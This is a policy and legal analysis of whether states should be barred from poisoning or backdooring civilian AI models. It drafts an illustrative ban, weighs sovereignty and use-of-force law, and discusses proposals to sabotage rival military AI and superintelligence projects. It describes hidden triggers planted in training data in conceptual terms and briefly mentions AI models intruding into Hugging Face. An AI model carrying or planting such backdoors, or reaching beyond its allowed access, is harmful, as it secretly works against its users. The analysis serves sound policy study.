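Governments are more likely to accept the line Maurer and colleagues drew. Their norm would let an intelligence service copy a bank's data but not covertly install anything capable of altering it. They thought that also banning spying would make the norm infeasible or cast doubt on its effectiveness. They left open whether investigators could distinguish an intrusion for spying from one that prepares for manipulation.

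A ban on poisoning could draw the same line and leave intelligence services free to steal weights or intercept traffic. It would still prohibit one method of espionage, since a backdoor could make an agent send a ministry's files to a foreign server. *Shades of Grey* calls for states to talk more frankly about which operations they regard as intelligence work, including both espionage and covert action. Poisoning would be a good test case because the same backdoor could be used for either.

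### Does the ban follow from the public core norm?

The argument from the public core norm has five premises and a conclusion:

1. States should not intentionally and substantially damage the general availability or integrity of the public core.
2. Widely used civilian AI models belong to the core, or resemble it closely enough to deserve the same protection.
3. Poisoning a model damages its integrity.
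4. That damage is general and substantial.
5. The state that poisons the model intends that damage.
6. Therefore, states should not poison widely used civilian AI models.

The first premise comes from the Commission, but states have endorsed only weaker language at the UN. The second is plausible for shared datasets and hubs, but less so for commercial services with competitors. The third is true of backdoors and altered files, but doubtful for propaganda that a model happens to absorb.

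The argument fails at its fourth premise, because a backdoor aimed at one health ministry may cause damage that is neither general nor substantial. A supporter could reply that the damage to integrity is already general because every user has a corrupted copy. Even if so, the damage must also be substantial, and it is hard to say that a dormant flaw has substantially damaged the model for a school that will never encounter the trigger.

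The fifth premise fails for the same attack if intent is read strictly. Even if all five premises were true of some operations, such as a broad attack that makes a model worse for everyone, they would support a ban only on those operations.

The tampering norm supports a shorter argument. The norm is that states should not tamper with products in development if doing so may substantially impair stability. Training is part of a model's development, planting a backdoor is tampering, and a backdoor in a widely used model may substantially impair stability. This argument does not depend on the existence of a public core, on general harm, or on an intention to cause such harm. Its weakest step is the claim that publishing a poisoned page counts as tampering, and a new norm could settle that by mentioning such pages.

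The tampering norm is therefore the better foundation for a ban. Interface, a European think tank, also ranks it among the existing norms that operators can most easily apply in *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), although it considers existing norms too ambiguous in general. But the Commission could not commit any government to the tampering norm. Supporters could present a ban on poisoning as a more precise version of norm I, which states have accepted, and borrow the reference to "data and algorithms" from the financial-data proposal.

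### An illustrative ban

No government or organisation has proposed the following sentence. It is an illustration, meant to show what a ban would have to settle:

> States should not secretly alter the data, weights or instructions of an AI model offered for civilian use, or plant material designed to give it hidden behaviour, if they intend the model to work against its users or know that it probably will. They should not knowingly support others who do this.

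The draft would bind only states, as the financial-data proposal would. Maurer and colleagues thought persuading states would be difficult enough without including anyone else. A state could not avoid the ban by hiring a contractor, because paying for an operation is a form of support.

It is harder to decide whether tolerating an operation should count as support. Maurer and colleagues counted knowingly tolerating private attackers. If the draft did the same, governments might have to police artists and activists who try to confuse AI models. It is safer to limit "support" to active help, such as money, orders or tools. This would let a government ignore hackers who poison foreign models on their own initiative, though norm C, on the misuse of a state's territory, might still apply.

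The draft counts a model as civilian if its developer offers it for civilian use, because soldiers and civilians often use the same models and the mix of users can change. A public chatbot would remain protected even if soldiers used it, but a separate version built for an army would not.

An adversary could object, with some justification, that this lets armed forces protect themselves by using civilian products. But the ban would not stop the adversary from spying on the army, or from attacking the army's own version of the model where other rules allow it.

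**Whether preparation counts.** A backdoor is preparation, because it does nothing until someone uses the trigger. A ban that applied only after visible harm would often come too late. The ban on altering financial data that Richard Clarke and Robert Knake proposed in 2010 included planting logic bombs, programs set to do damage at a chosen moment. Interface treats placing malware in civilian infrastructure for later disruption as a warning sign of irresponsible conduct.

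The draft would apply as soon as a state altered the data or published the trigger, even if no model had learned it yet. It would not cover laboratory research, the purchase of a lapsed domain that the state had not yet used, or an intrusion that only copied files. An intruder who could copy a dataset could often alter it too, so a victim might not know whether the state intended to copy the data or alter it. Despite this uncertainty, the draft would not ban access alone, because that would also ban spying.

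The draft ban requires **knowledge or intent**. It covers the attacker in the health-ministry case, who intends the model to work against some of its users, because it does not require an intention to harm users in general. Including knowledge extends the ban to a state that corrupts a shared dataset to reach a rival's army, knowing that civilian models will probably fail too. The ban would not cover recklessness or accidents, such as the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

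Interface is stricter about operations that injure or kill people, which it considers irresponsible whatever the operator intended. A separate rule for such cases would be reasonable. But if the draft dropped its requirement of intent or knowledge, any secret change that went wrong could become a breach, including a well-meant repair.

The draft does not require the harm to be general or substantial, so a state would breach it by secretly making a model favour one aircraft manufacturer when advising buyers. Governments might consider that too trivial for an international norm. They could protest only about serious cases, which seems better than adding a threshold that would exclude a targeted backdoor in a hospital's model.

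The ban also leaves out some harmful conduct. It does not cover taking a service offline, or running a state site that openly fills the web with faulty code, unless the code is designed to give a model hidden behaviour. Extending the ban to all misleading material would cover propaganda and raise the same free-expression problems as the Pravda network. Maurer and colleagues worried that forbidding one specific activity might seem to tolerate others. The 2021 UN guidance addressed a similar problem by adding that leaving infrastructure off its list of critical examples did not mean condoning attacks on it. A ban on poisoning could include a similar note.

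### Artists, researchers, developers and armed forces

In January 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free program that lets artists make small changes to their pictures before publishing them. A person looking at an altered picture of a cow still sees a cow, but a model that trains on enough of these pictures may start to confuse cows with leather handbags. The researchers want to make it more expensive for companies to train on pictures without permission.

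This is data poisoning, and it could affect everyone who asks the model for a picture of a cow. If image models were part of a protected core, an artist who used Nightshade would be intentionally damaging the models' integrity. One artist's pictures would probably not do substantial damage, but a large campaign might. Under the public core norm, states also should not "knowingly allow" such damage, so governments could come under pressure to stop artists from protecting their work. The draft avoids this because it applies only to states. A culture ministry that paid for the program might still count as supporting poisoning, so an explanatory note should exempt people who alter their own work to discourage unlicensed training.

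Security researchers need some protection even under a norm that binds only states, because some of them work for governments. The UK's AI Security Institute helped train the poisoned models in the 250-document experiment. That work would not breach the draft, since the team did not offer the models for civilian use. A government laboratory that placed a harmless trigger in a public dataset to demonstrate a weakness would not breach it either, because it would not expect the model to work against anyone.

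A state caught planting a real backdoor might claim it was doing research too. The claim would be more credible if the state had asked the dataset's owner for permission or promptly disclosed the test. The 2021 UN guidance suggests that states consider legal protections for researchers and penetration testers, who break into systems to find weaknesses. A norm that bound private actors would make those protections more important, because independent researchers would have to show that any damage was insubstantial or unintended.

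Developers constantly decide what to include in their training data, and some of those decisions make a model worse at certain tasks. The draft would not cover Moonshot's removal of material on cyberattacks, which the company itself chose and announced. Rivals and governments could present disputed choices about data as sabotage if the norm bound developers. But because the draft leaves developers out, a company that agreed to hide a backdoor for a government would not itself be in breach, even though the Commission expected companies to reject attempts to compromise their products. National laws against hidden functions, which the UN guidance already suggests, could fill that gap.

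The closest parallel for military models is in the financial-data proposal, where Schmitt and Maurer wrote that data or algorithms unique to the armed forces, such as those needed to pay soldiers, would be "fair game". By the same reasoning, a model that only an army uses would fall outside the ban. This exemption is harder to apply when the army's developer trains on public data. A state might poison a shared dataset with a trigger that only soldiers would type. Civilian models trained on that dataset would learn the trigger too, but the state could argue that it did not expect those models to work against their users.

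The draft does not clearly forbid this. Governments could close the gap by banning any secret backdoor in data that civilian developers share, whatever its target. Such a ban would be easier to apply and would follow the Commission's distinction between altering a few devices and altering a whole product line. Armed forces would probably resist it because they would lose a way to reach enemy models they cannot attack directly.

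| Conduct | Public core norm, if it covered AI models | Draft ban |
|---|---|---|
| Artists alter their own pictures to confuse models | Possibly a breach if a large campaign does substantial damage | Not covered |
| Activists feed deliberate errors to crawlers | Possibly a breach, for the same reason | Not covered |
| A researcher plants a harmless trigger in a public dataset | Not a breach, since the damage is not substantial | Not covered |
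| A developer openly leaves out some training data | Probably not a breach, though rivals could dispute it | Not covered |
| A developer hides a backdoor for its own profit | A breach if the damage is general and substantial | Not covered unless a state supports it |
| A state orders a developer to hide a backdoor aimed at one ministry | Disputed | Covered |
| A state corrupts a model that only an army uses | Not a breach, since the model is not public | Not covered |

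## International law and the case for keeping sabotage available

The draft ban on poisoning would be voluntary, so its value depends partly on what binding law already forbids. If the law already prohibits states from poisoning civilian models, norm F would protect any model that a country has designated as critical, and injured states could claim reparation without a new norm. If it doesn't, the ban would fill a gap, but some states may want to keep the option of poisoning these models.

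Suppose state A, in peacetime, breaks into servers in state B and alters a public dataset. A company trains a model on it, and hospitals and ministries in many countries use the model. The poisoned data creates a backdoor that activates only when state C's health ministry uses the model. Nothing stops working, and nobody notices for months.

### Three views of sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there. Governments disagree about whether a foreign state breaks international law merely by infringing that authority online. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts their positions into three camps and applies each to AI.

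France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access breaches international law. The African Union's position, adopted in January 2024 on behalf of 55 states and reproduced in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, rejects any minimum threshold of harm. The African Union warns that a threshold would in practice favour the most powerful states, because technical capabilities are so unequal. On this view, A broke the law when it entered B's servers, even if the company had thrown away the altered data the next day.

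Most Western governments require harmful effects. They broadly follow the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study by legal experts hosted by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Under the Manual, the relevant effects are physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions, such as holding elections. Kurosaki accepts that a model with a backdoor is arguably impaired from the start, but points out that nobody can show this until the backdoor does something. The law would then protect B only after the harm had appeared. According to Just Security's *Austria's Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law*, the Manual's experts were divided over the similar question of whether placing malware in a system breaches sovereignty if it has no other effect.

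Austria's position suggests a partial solution. In an example from CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*, a foreign ministry discovers spies in its network and has to shut everything down while technicians clean it. Austria treats the spying as a violation of sovereignty. By the same reasoning, B could count withdrawing the dataset and retraining the model as a loss of functionality, but only once someone had discovered the poisoning.

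The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule that a cyber operation can break, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position. In a 2016 speech, the State Department's legal adviser said that remote operations on another state's devices were not unlawful in themselves, particularly when they had little or no effect. Visek (2024) cited that speech in *International Law and Cyberspace* when setting out the American view. Kurosaki attributes both countries' caution to their intelligence agencies, whose work a strict rule would make unlawful.

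| View of sovereignty | Altering the dataset | Copying a model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access is a breach (France, African Union) | Unlawful from the moment of entry | Unlawful from the moment of entry |
| Harmful effects are required (Tallinn Manual, most Western states) | Disputed while the backdoor is dormant, but probably unlawful once it does serious harm | Usually not a breach, because the model keeps working |
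| No separate rule (United Kingdom) or no clear position (United States) | No clear breach without coercion or force | No clear breach without coercion or force |

Kurosaki argues that the strict view suits AI best because it protects a developer at the moment of intrusion. It does protect a developer against a break-in, but a state that publishes a web page containing a trigger has not entered anyone's servers. The draft ban would cover that page, while a rule against unauthorised access would not.

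The strict view also helps B more than it helps C, the intended victim. Under the African Union's text, an operation against computers in one state may breach another state's sovereignty if it causes effects there, such as a loss of functionality. C and every other country that used the model would therefore each have to show some harm on their own territory.

Kurosaki believes that customary law, which develops from what states do and what they accept as legally required, is moving towards the strict view. In Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller also welcomes the African position. But ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports a 2026 analysis by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu that suggests otherwise. They found that 27 of NATO's 32 members had stated a position,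 ten of them only through a joint EU declaration. Most treat sovereignty as a rule but would not consider an operation with negligible effects a breach. These countries include several of the most capable cyber powers, so it is too early to call the strict view settled law.

China and Russia are a difficult case because they invoke sovereignty while other states accuse them of constantly violating it. Kurosaki replies that these alleged violations don't weaken the rule. A state weakens a rule by claiming a right to break it, and China and Russia instead deny the intrusions. This is sound legal doctrine, though a government might deny hacking just to avoid sanctions, not because it accepts the rule.

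### Stealing weights instead of altering data

If A had copied the company's weights and left the data alone, the model would have kept working and B would have had a weaker case. The Tallinn experts concluded that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the method used may be unlawful. Canada, New Zealand and the United States take a similar view. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues that this position is now hard to defend, because the African Union considers spying on data held in a state's territory a violation of sovereignty whether or not it does harm. Austria says more cautiously that industrial espionage against companies "may also violate" sovereignty.

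In 2015 the United States discovered that intruders had taken the background-check records of more than 21 million people from a government personnel office. American officials suspected China, but a former director of the CIA and NSA called the theft "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki thinks Washington would be less calm about the theft of model weights. It briefly imposed export controls on advanced weights after finding that the controls were necessary for national security, so it would have difficulty arguing that losing those weights is trivial. A thief can also remove a model's safeguards, and the owner cannot recall the copy.

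A state whose model weights are stolen still has a working model and loses only its exclusive use of it, so Kurosaki goes too far in writing that such a state loses the capability itself. The draft ban can therefore reasonably leave theft out, even if governments come to treat both theft and poisoning as unlawful.

### Coercion and the use of force

The rule against intervention applies whichever view of sovereignty a government takes. It forbids a state to coerce another state on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. Kurosaki believes that poisoning falls outside the British version of this rule, because secretly corrupting data does not take away a government's freedom to choose its policies.

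That seems too sweeping. In *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a 2022 speech as the UK's attorney general, Braverman said an operation could be coercive even if nobody could identify a specific decision the victim had been forced to make. Her examples of potentially unlawful conduct included disrupting the supply of essential medicines and vaccines. If the backdoor led C's health ministry to send vaccines to the wrong places, that would be close to this example. A backdoor that had not yet disrupted anything would be much harder to fit into her list.

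The African Union's version of the rule could apply earlier. It treats an unsuccessful attempt at coercion as unlawful and does not require the victim to lose all freedom of choice. If A planted the backdoor to put pressure on C's government, it might have broken the rule before anyone used the trigger. If A only wanted C's hospitals to perform badly, it could argue that it was not trying to control any decision.

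Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, also treat intent as central. Their 2024 essay, published in the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* on Articles of War, a blog run by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, considers whether the United States could lawfully poison the data behind China's AI research. They argue that corrupting data is not coercive in itself, but may become so if the state doing it intends to dictate the other state's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. C might therefore have a better claim than a country whose research had only slowed down.

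The UN Charter's ban on the use of force sets a higher threshold. Governments usually ask whether a cyber operation's consequences resemble those of a conventional attack. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to qualify. They note that many people consider Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, a use of force, but that no state has officially said so. They were writing about research data, however, and a corrupted hospital model could kill people. Austria says that cyber activity leading to injury or death is an unlawful use of force. C would still have to prove that the backdoor caused a death, which could be difficult if a doctor had reviewed and followed the model's advice.

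### Why the law of armed conflict arrives too late

In war, humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from military targets and to avoid excessive civilian harm. A poisoning operation could count as an attack under these rules if its planners could reasonably expect it to injure people, even months later. Jonathan Kwik's *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024) examines measures used to confuse an enemy's AI. It proposes that legal responsibility should sometimes pass from the army using the AI to the opponent who made it fail, depending again on what harm that opponent could foresee.

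International humanitarian law applies only once an armed conflict exists. Samuel White of the National University of Singapore explains in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that states have most reason to poison data before a war, so that an enemy's systems fail when fighting begins. If war later breaks out, humanitarian law governs how the armies use the corrupted system, but it does not cover the peacetime act that corrupted it. Human rights law may help where harm to civilians was foreseeable, but it applies only in limited ways to people abroad.

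White suggests using the Martens Clause to fill this gap. The clause, which dates from the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, provides that people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the demands of public conscience in cases no treaty covers. White would ask whether the state could foresee harm to civilians, how essential the affected system was, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. Sabotaging a dataset used to train hospital models would raise concern on all three counts.

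The proposal offers useful moral guidance but is weak as law. Many lawyers think the clause applies only in armed conflict, and the original text supports them because it presents the clause as a stopgap until states agree on a fuller code of the laws of war. White accepts that extending it to peacetime would neither produce precise rules nor help identify the attacker. The draft ban would at least specify what conduct is forbidden, although it would have no legal force.

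### What the injured state may do in response

B can always respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats or imposing many kinds of sanctions. It doesn't need to show that A broke the law. If A did break the law, B may also take countermeasures, meaning normally unlawful acts that the law permits in order to make A stop and repair the damage. Examples include suspending a treaty obligation or disrupting the servers used for the operation.

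In Austria's account, countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force. The injured state must first call on the responsible state to stop and give notice of its plans, though it may skip the notice in an emergency. If it acts and turns out to be wrong about the law, it has itself committed a breach. Britain's refusal to recognise a separate rule of sovereignty therefore limits its own options after someone poisons a British dataset, because the poisoning may not breach any rule that Britain recognises.

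Without a breach, B could only plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act taken against a grave and imminent peril. Kurosaki observes that a dormant backdoor fits this plea poorly, since the victim may not know when or whether it will cause harm.

Even the strict view of sovereignty helps less here than Kurosaki suggests. He calls it a "normative firewall" that lets victims invoke responsibility and take countermeasures, but the African Union expressly reserves its position on whether countermeasures in cyberspace are lawful. It also denies that a victim may exercise enforcement powers on another state's territory in response to a cyberattack. A country that adopted the African Union's position in full could confidently say that A had broken the law, but not that it was entitled to hack A's servers in return.

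Other users of the model would face a further obstacle, because normally only an injured state may take countermeasures. Estonia argued in 2019 that other states should be able to help, and several governments now accept this when an attacker breaches an obligation owed to the whole international community. Austria is among them, but it believes cyber activities would rarely breach such an obligation. Supporters of a protected AI core might hope to make poisoning one of these rare breaches, but a voluntary norm could not do that by itself. The norm could still give these countries a reason to impose sanctions together, whatever their views on sovereignty.

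### Poisoning as a lawful tool

The lawyers Corn and Jensen conclude that carefully designed operations could slow China's AI research without crossing any legal threshold, because no rule of international law makes sabotage unlawful as such. They say they are not advocating such operations. They place them in a long history of peacetime sabotage, including American efforts during the Cold War to pass sabotaged software to the Soviet Union. States have often preferred sabotage to open force because it can delay a threat without starting a war.

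Their essay tests poisoning against the rules on force and intervention but does not apply a separate rule of sovereignty. This makes sense for American planners, whose government has not committed itself to such a rule. The African Union would consider the same operation unlawful as soon as an American agency entered a Chinese server.

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, recommends poisoning rivals' military AI. He argues that a cheap operation could make an enemy distrust its own targeting or surveillance systems and rely on slower human decisions. In his view, the president could authorise this under Title 50 of the US Code, which covers covert action, meaning activity intended to influence conditions abroad without revealing the government's role. Covert action requires a formal presidential finding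 and notice to Congress.

Those requirements provide some political control, but American authorisation does not make an operation lawful under international law. As a matter of policy, Conti would also apply the principles of humanitarian law in peacetime. Planners would target only military systems, avoid those that support civilian infrastructure, and design hidden behaviour to appear only in clearly defined military situations.

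Conti acknowledges the risks. A rival could retaliate in kind, and the United States is particularly exposed because its armed forces and their suppliers use open-source, commercial and foreign data. If a corrupted system killed civilians, its owner could blame the United States. Poisoning might also erode trust in AI worldwide. Conti considers these risks acceptable to protect American troops. But if the American military depends so heavily on shared data, it would also benefit from a rule that kept states from corrupting that data.

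### Deterring dangerous AI projects

The most ambitious argument for keeping sabotage available concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states threaten to sabotage one another's attempts to build it, in order to deter a race. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

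The argument begins with the fear that a country with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps make its rivals' nuclear forces useless. Its rivals could not rely on its promises to use the technology peacefully. The developer might also lose control of the system, endangering its allies as well as its enemies. Other powers would therefore be tempted to stop the project before it succeeded. If every government knew this in advance, none would have much to gain from racing.

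The threatened measures become more severe if a project continues. *Superintelligence Strategy* ranks the theft of weights and covert sabotage as similarly severe, below open cyberattacks and physical strikes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) examines the proposal as one of several possible futures and lists model poisoning among the possible steps, alongside cyberattacks and the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

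The main trigger for sabotage in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without people. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center, want states to discuss such red lines, agree on ways to inspect each other's data centres, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panic. They see the threat of sabotage as a route to verified agreements, since few governments would trust a voluntary halt that nobody could enforce.

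Even supporters of the draft ban should take this argument seriously. If a project really could end in catastrophe, delaying it by corrupting some files would be far better than losing control of it or bombing the building. A ban on all sabotage might remove the least violent option when it was most needed.

### Would the threat work?

Deterrence through sabotage requires states to know what their rivals are doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. A government could miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project by mistake. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise says stability depends on each side being able to see the other's work and sabotage it.

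Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is fair, but a government that had publicly promised to attack after a certain point would be under more pressure to act on doubtful intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja also estimate that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks.

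A second dispute is whether the threatened loss is large enough to deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whose criticism Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a country loses its program whether it gives up voluntarily or waits for an attack, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still slow the program, and that protecting the program would use up resources. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to delay a rival, but it is weaker evidence that the threat would prevent a race.

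In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford also doubts the comparison with nuclear deterrence. He and Oscar Delaney questioned whether one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China were only months apart, and whether states could retaliate reliably or identify an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that autonomous research could turn a short lead into a large one. They also say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or attribution, because it aims to disable a project before it becomes dangerous.

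Better defences could make the arrangement more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learn to resist covert sabotage and cyberattacks, the only credible threat left might be a missile strike. Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's data centres in 2026 showed that a state will hit such buildings in wartime, but a missile strike in peacetime could start a war.

Two other RAND proposals put more weight on reducing the fear that would cause an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making America's AI systems more resilient, so that disrupting them would achieve less. The draft ban fits these approaches well, because it would give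 each country less reason to suspect that its ordinary AI systems were already compromised.

The legal case for MAIM is also weak. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war and that sabotage would be self-defence. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence only if there is an armed attack, which many states take to include an imminent one. Corn and Jensen, who are sympathetic to keeping sabotage available, found China's AI development extremely unlikely to meet that test. They also thought that in most cases it would not be a prohibited intervention, so it would not justify countermeasures either. Austria's position is that the law of countermeasures does not justify planting hidden malware in another country's networks before that country has done anything wrong.

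Supporters could reply that this law was not written with superintelligence in mind, or they could plead necessity. A government facing an imminent loss of control could more plausibly claim grave peril than the victim of a dormant backdoor could. But necessity applies only in narrow circumstances, and most lawyers would not accept it as an excuse for a missile strike.

### Could a civilian ban coexist with this policy?

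A narrow ban could coexist with much of the case for keeping sabotage available. The draft covers models offered for civilian use, while MAIM targets projects that could produce superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes destabilising projects from consumer AI services, and Conti's proposal is aimed at military systems. In theory, a government could promise not to corrupt a foreign hospital's chatbot while reserving the right to interfere with a secret military model or a dangerous research project.

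In practice, these systems often share parts. The company building the most advanced unreleased model may also run a popular chatbot and use the same data, software and staff for both. It may later release the research model to the public. If the ban protected every model companies intended to sell, it would cover most of the projects that worry Hendrycks and his colleagues. But if protection began only on the day of release, a state could plant a backdoor in a model shortly before then.

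A better approach would distinguish stopping a project from corrupting what it produces. A state that makes a training run fail delays the developer, but no user receives a model that secretly works against them. The draft does not forbid making a run fail, copying weights or taking a computing centre offline, though other law may. The ban would therefore remove one tool from the MAIM proposal and leave most of the others.

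A hidden backdoor, which the norm would exclude, is also poorly suited to deterrence. It cannot deter rivals who do not know about it, though a general belief that sabotage is possible may deter them. If the fear is that a powerful system will escape human control, adding hidden behaviour that its developer does not know about could make the system more dangerous.

Governments would have to give up more in the military case. Conti's advice to confine hidden behaviour to military situations does not fully protect civilians whose models train on the same data. The stricter ban, which covers any secret backdoor in shared civilian data, would protect them, but it would limit the operations Conti recommends to data that only an enemy's military uses.

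Suspicion would remain a problem under any version of the ban. A laboratory that discovers an intruder may not be able to tell whether the aim was to spy, to delay a dangerous project or to corrupt a public model. The intruder's government could claim whichever purpose the ban allowed, and the victim might not believe it. Hendrycks and Khoja's proposals for inspections and continuing talks could help, because governments that had explained which projects they considered dangerous would find it harder to pass off corrupting a hospital model as deterrence.

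The United States and Britain have a particular reason to consider such a compromise. Both belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative whose 24 signatories have promised to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". But neither wants a rule of sovereignty that would make much of its own spying unlawful. Kurosaki says that the United States can no longer put off choosing between its legal position and its AI policy, and suggests that one option is for allies to issue joint statements on norms. A ban limited to secret tampering with civilian models would let both governments condemn the conduct they fear without first settling the argument about sovereignty.

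## The UN Global Mechanism and the prospects of adoption

The draft ban on poisoning would have the most influence if states adopted it in the Global Mechanism, the permanent UN forum on digital security. That will be difficult, because any state there can block a text, and many governments want to implement the eleven existing norms before writing new ones. Even after adoption, victims would have to show who had poisoned a model.

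### From proposal to agreed text

The Mechanism reports to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. All states meet in a plenary once a year, and two informal thematic groups work on particular problems. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the first group's subject as emerging threats and technological developments that affect critical infrastructure. Australia and Egypt lead this group, while Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the second, which covers the skills and institutions that states need to protect themselves. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled both groups' first meetings for 7–11 December 2026, so neither had made recommendations by the start of that month.

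A norm against poisoning would probably go through five stages:

1. A state, or several together, proposes it in the plenary or in a working paper.
2. The first thematic group discusses it, with outside experts if states allow them in.
3. The group's leaders consult states and send a draft recommendation to the plenary.
4. The plenary adopts the text by consensus, meaning that no state objects.
5. The General Assembly endorses the result, as it endorsed the report that created the Mechanism.

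States already disagree about the third stage. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on 20 July, the Netherlands asks for oral reports only, arguing that negotiating written recommendations would use up the groups' time and overburden small delegations. Germany would let written recommendations go forward if states had agreed on them between meetings. Under the Dutch approach, the thematic group could argue for a norm, but diplomats would have to settle its wording in a plenary that lasts five days a year.

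Procedure has slowed the Global Mechanism from the start. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that states ended their organisational session in March without agreeing on an agenda. They adopted one only in July. China objected to letting the chair choose topics based on how much support they had, which it said would turn consensus into a kind of vote.

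EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* calls the consensus rule a de facto veto and expects the forum to implement existing norms more than produce new ones. It adds that earlier UN groups reached agreement partly because their mandates were about to expire, and a permanent body has no such deadline. The closest thing to a deadline is a review conference in the fifth year of each cycle, which would be 2030, though its main task is to examine how the Mechanism works.

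### AI, cables and data centres at the July plenary

Most governments that mentioned AI in July described it as a weapon that finds software flaws faster and makes fraud more convincing. A few also described it as a target. Mexico listed risks to the security of models, the integrity of data and the AI supply chain, and called AI a layer on which critical infrastructure is coming to depend. Colombia wanted effective measures to protect AI systems from attack, Singapore spoke of needing to "defend AI as a target", and Estonia named poisoning. In the debate on threats, none of the four cited a case or asked for a rule against such attacks. Estonia also said the Mechanism was not the place to negotiate international rules on AI governance.

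Switzerland came closest to the language of the public core. It was concerned about threats to infrastructure essential to the internet's general availability and integrity, including submarine cables, satellite networks and data centres. But it saw no need for new norms on AI, because the existing ones do not depend on any particular technology. A government can therefore accept the reasoning behind a protected core and still oppose a new norm extending it to AI.

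Small states had more direct experience of losing cables. Tonga, speaking for members of the Pacific Islands Forum, said that undersea cables were often their only link to the global internet. Nauru had received its first cable only the year before. According to the United Nations transcript for 21 July, Ghana recalled the cable damage that disrupted its digital services in 2024, and Bangladesh asked for confidence-building measures devoted to cables. Botswana warned that a single attack on a major cloud provider could cut off essential public services. Supporters of an AI core have no comparable outage to cite, which makes their proposal easier to postpone.

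UNIDIR notes that states also wanted to avoid duplicating other UN work on AI. The other main forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The Mechanism's chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, also co-chairs the Dialogue, so she is well placed to prevent each forum from leaving the subject to the other. A ban on state sabotage fits the Mechanism better because it concerns what governments do to one another's systems rather than how developers should build them.

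### What the main governments want

Russia's delegation emphasised legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association that takes part in the talks. NAIIS itself argues that binding obligations could help preserve the integrity of supply chains and prevent the spread of malicious software and hardware. A ban on backdoors in AI models would suit that aim, but Russia might insist on putting it in a treaty. France regretted that those promoting an alternative treaty were also the first to violate the UN Charter. According to PIR Center's *CHAPTER 6. INTERNATIONAL INFORMATION SECURITY AND RUSSIA'S NATIONAL INTERESTS*, Russia's wish for binding rules has conflicted with other states' preference for softer ones for decades.

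During the July session, **China**'s Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which says that no country shall sabotage others' critical infrastructure by cyber means. Unlike norm F, this prohibition is not limited to acts that international law already forbids. Its examples of critical infrastructure include finance, public services and even the defence industry, but not AI models. The paper also calls for international rules that keep pace with technology and for a global system to test the risks of large models. Such tests might look for backdoors, though China would presumably want a say in what counts as a risk. China also insists that every country may choose its own AI technology, which gives it a reason to support a rule that makes foreign models, including Chinese ones, easier to trust.

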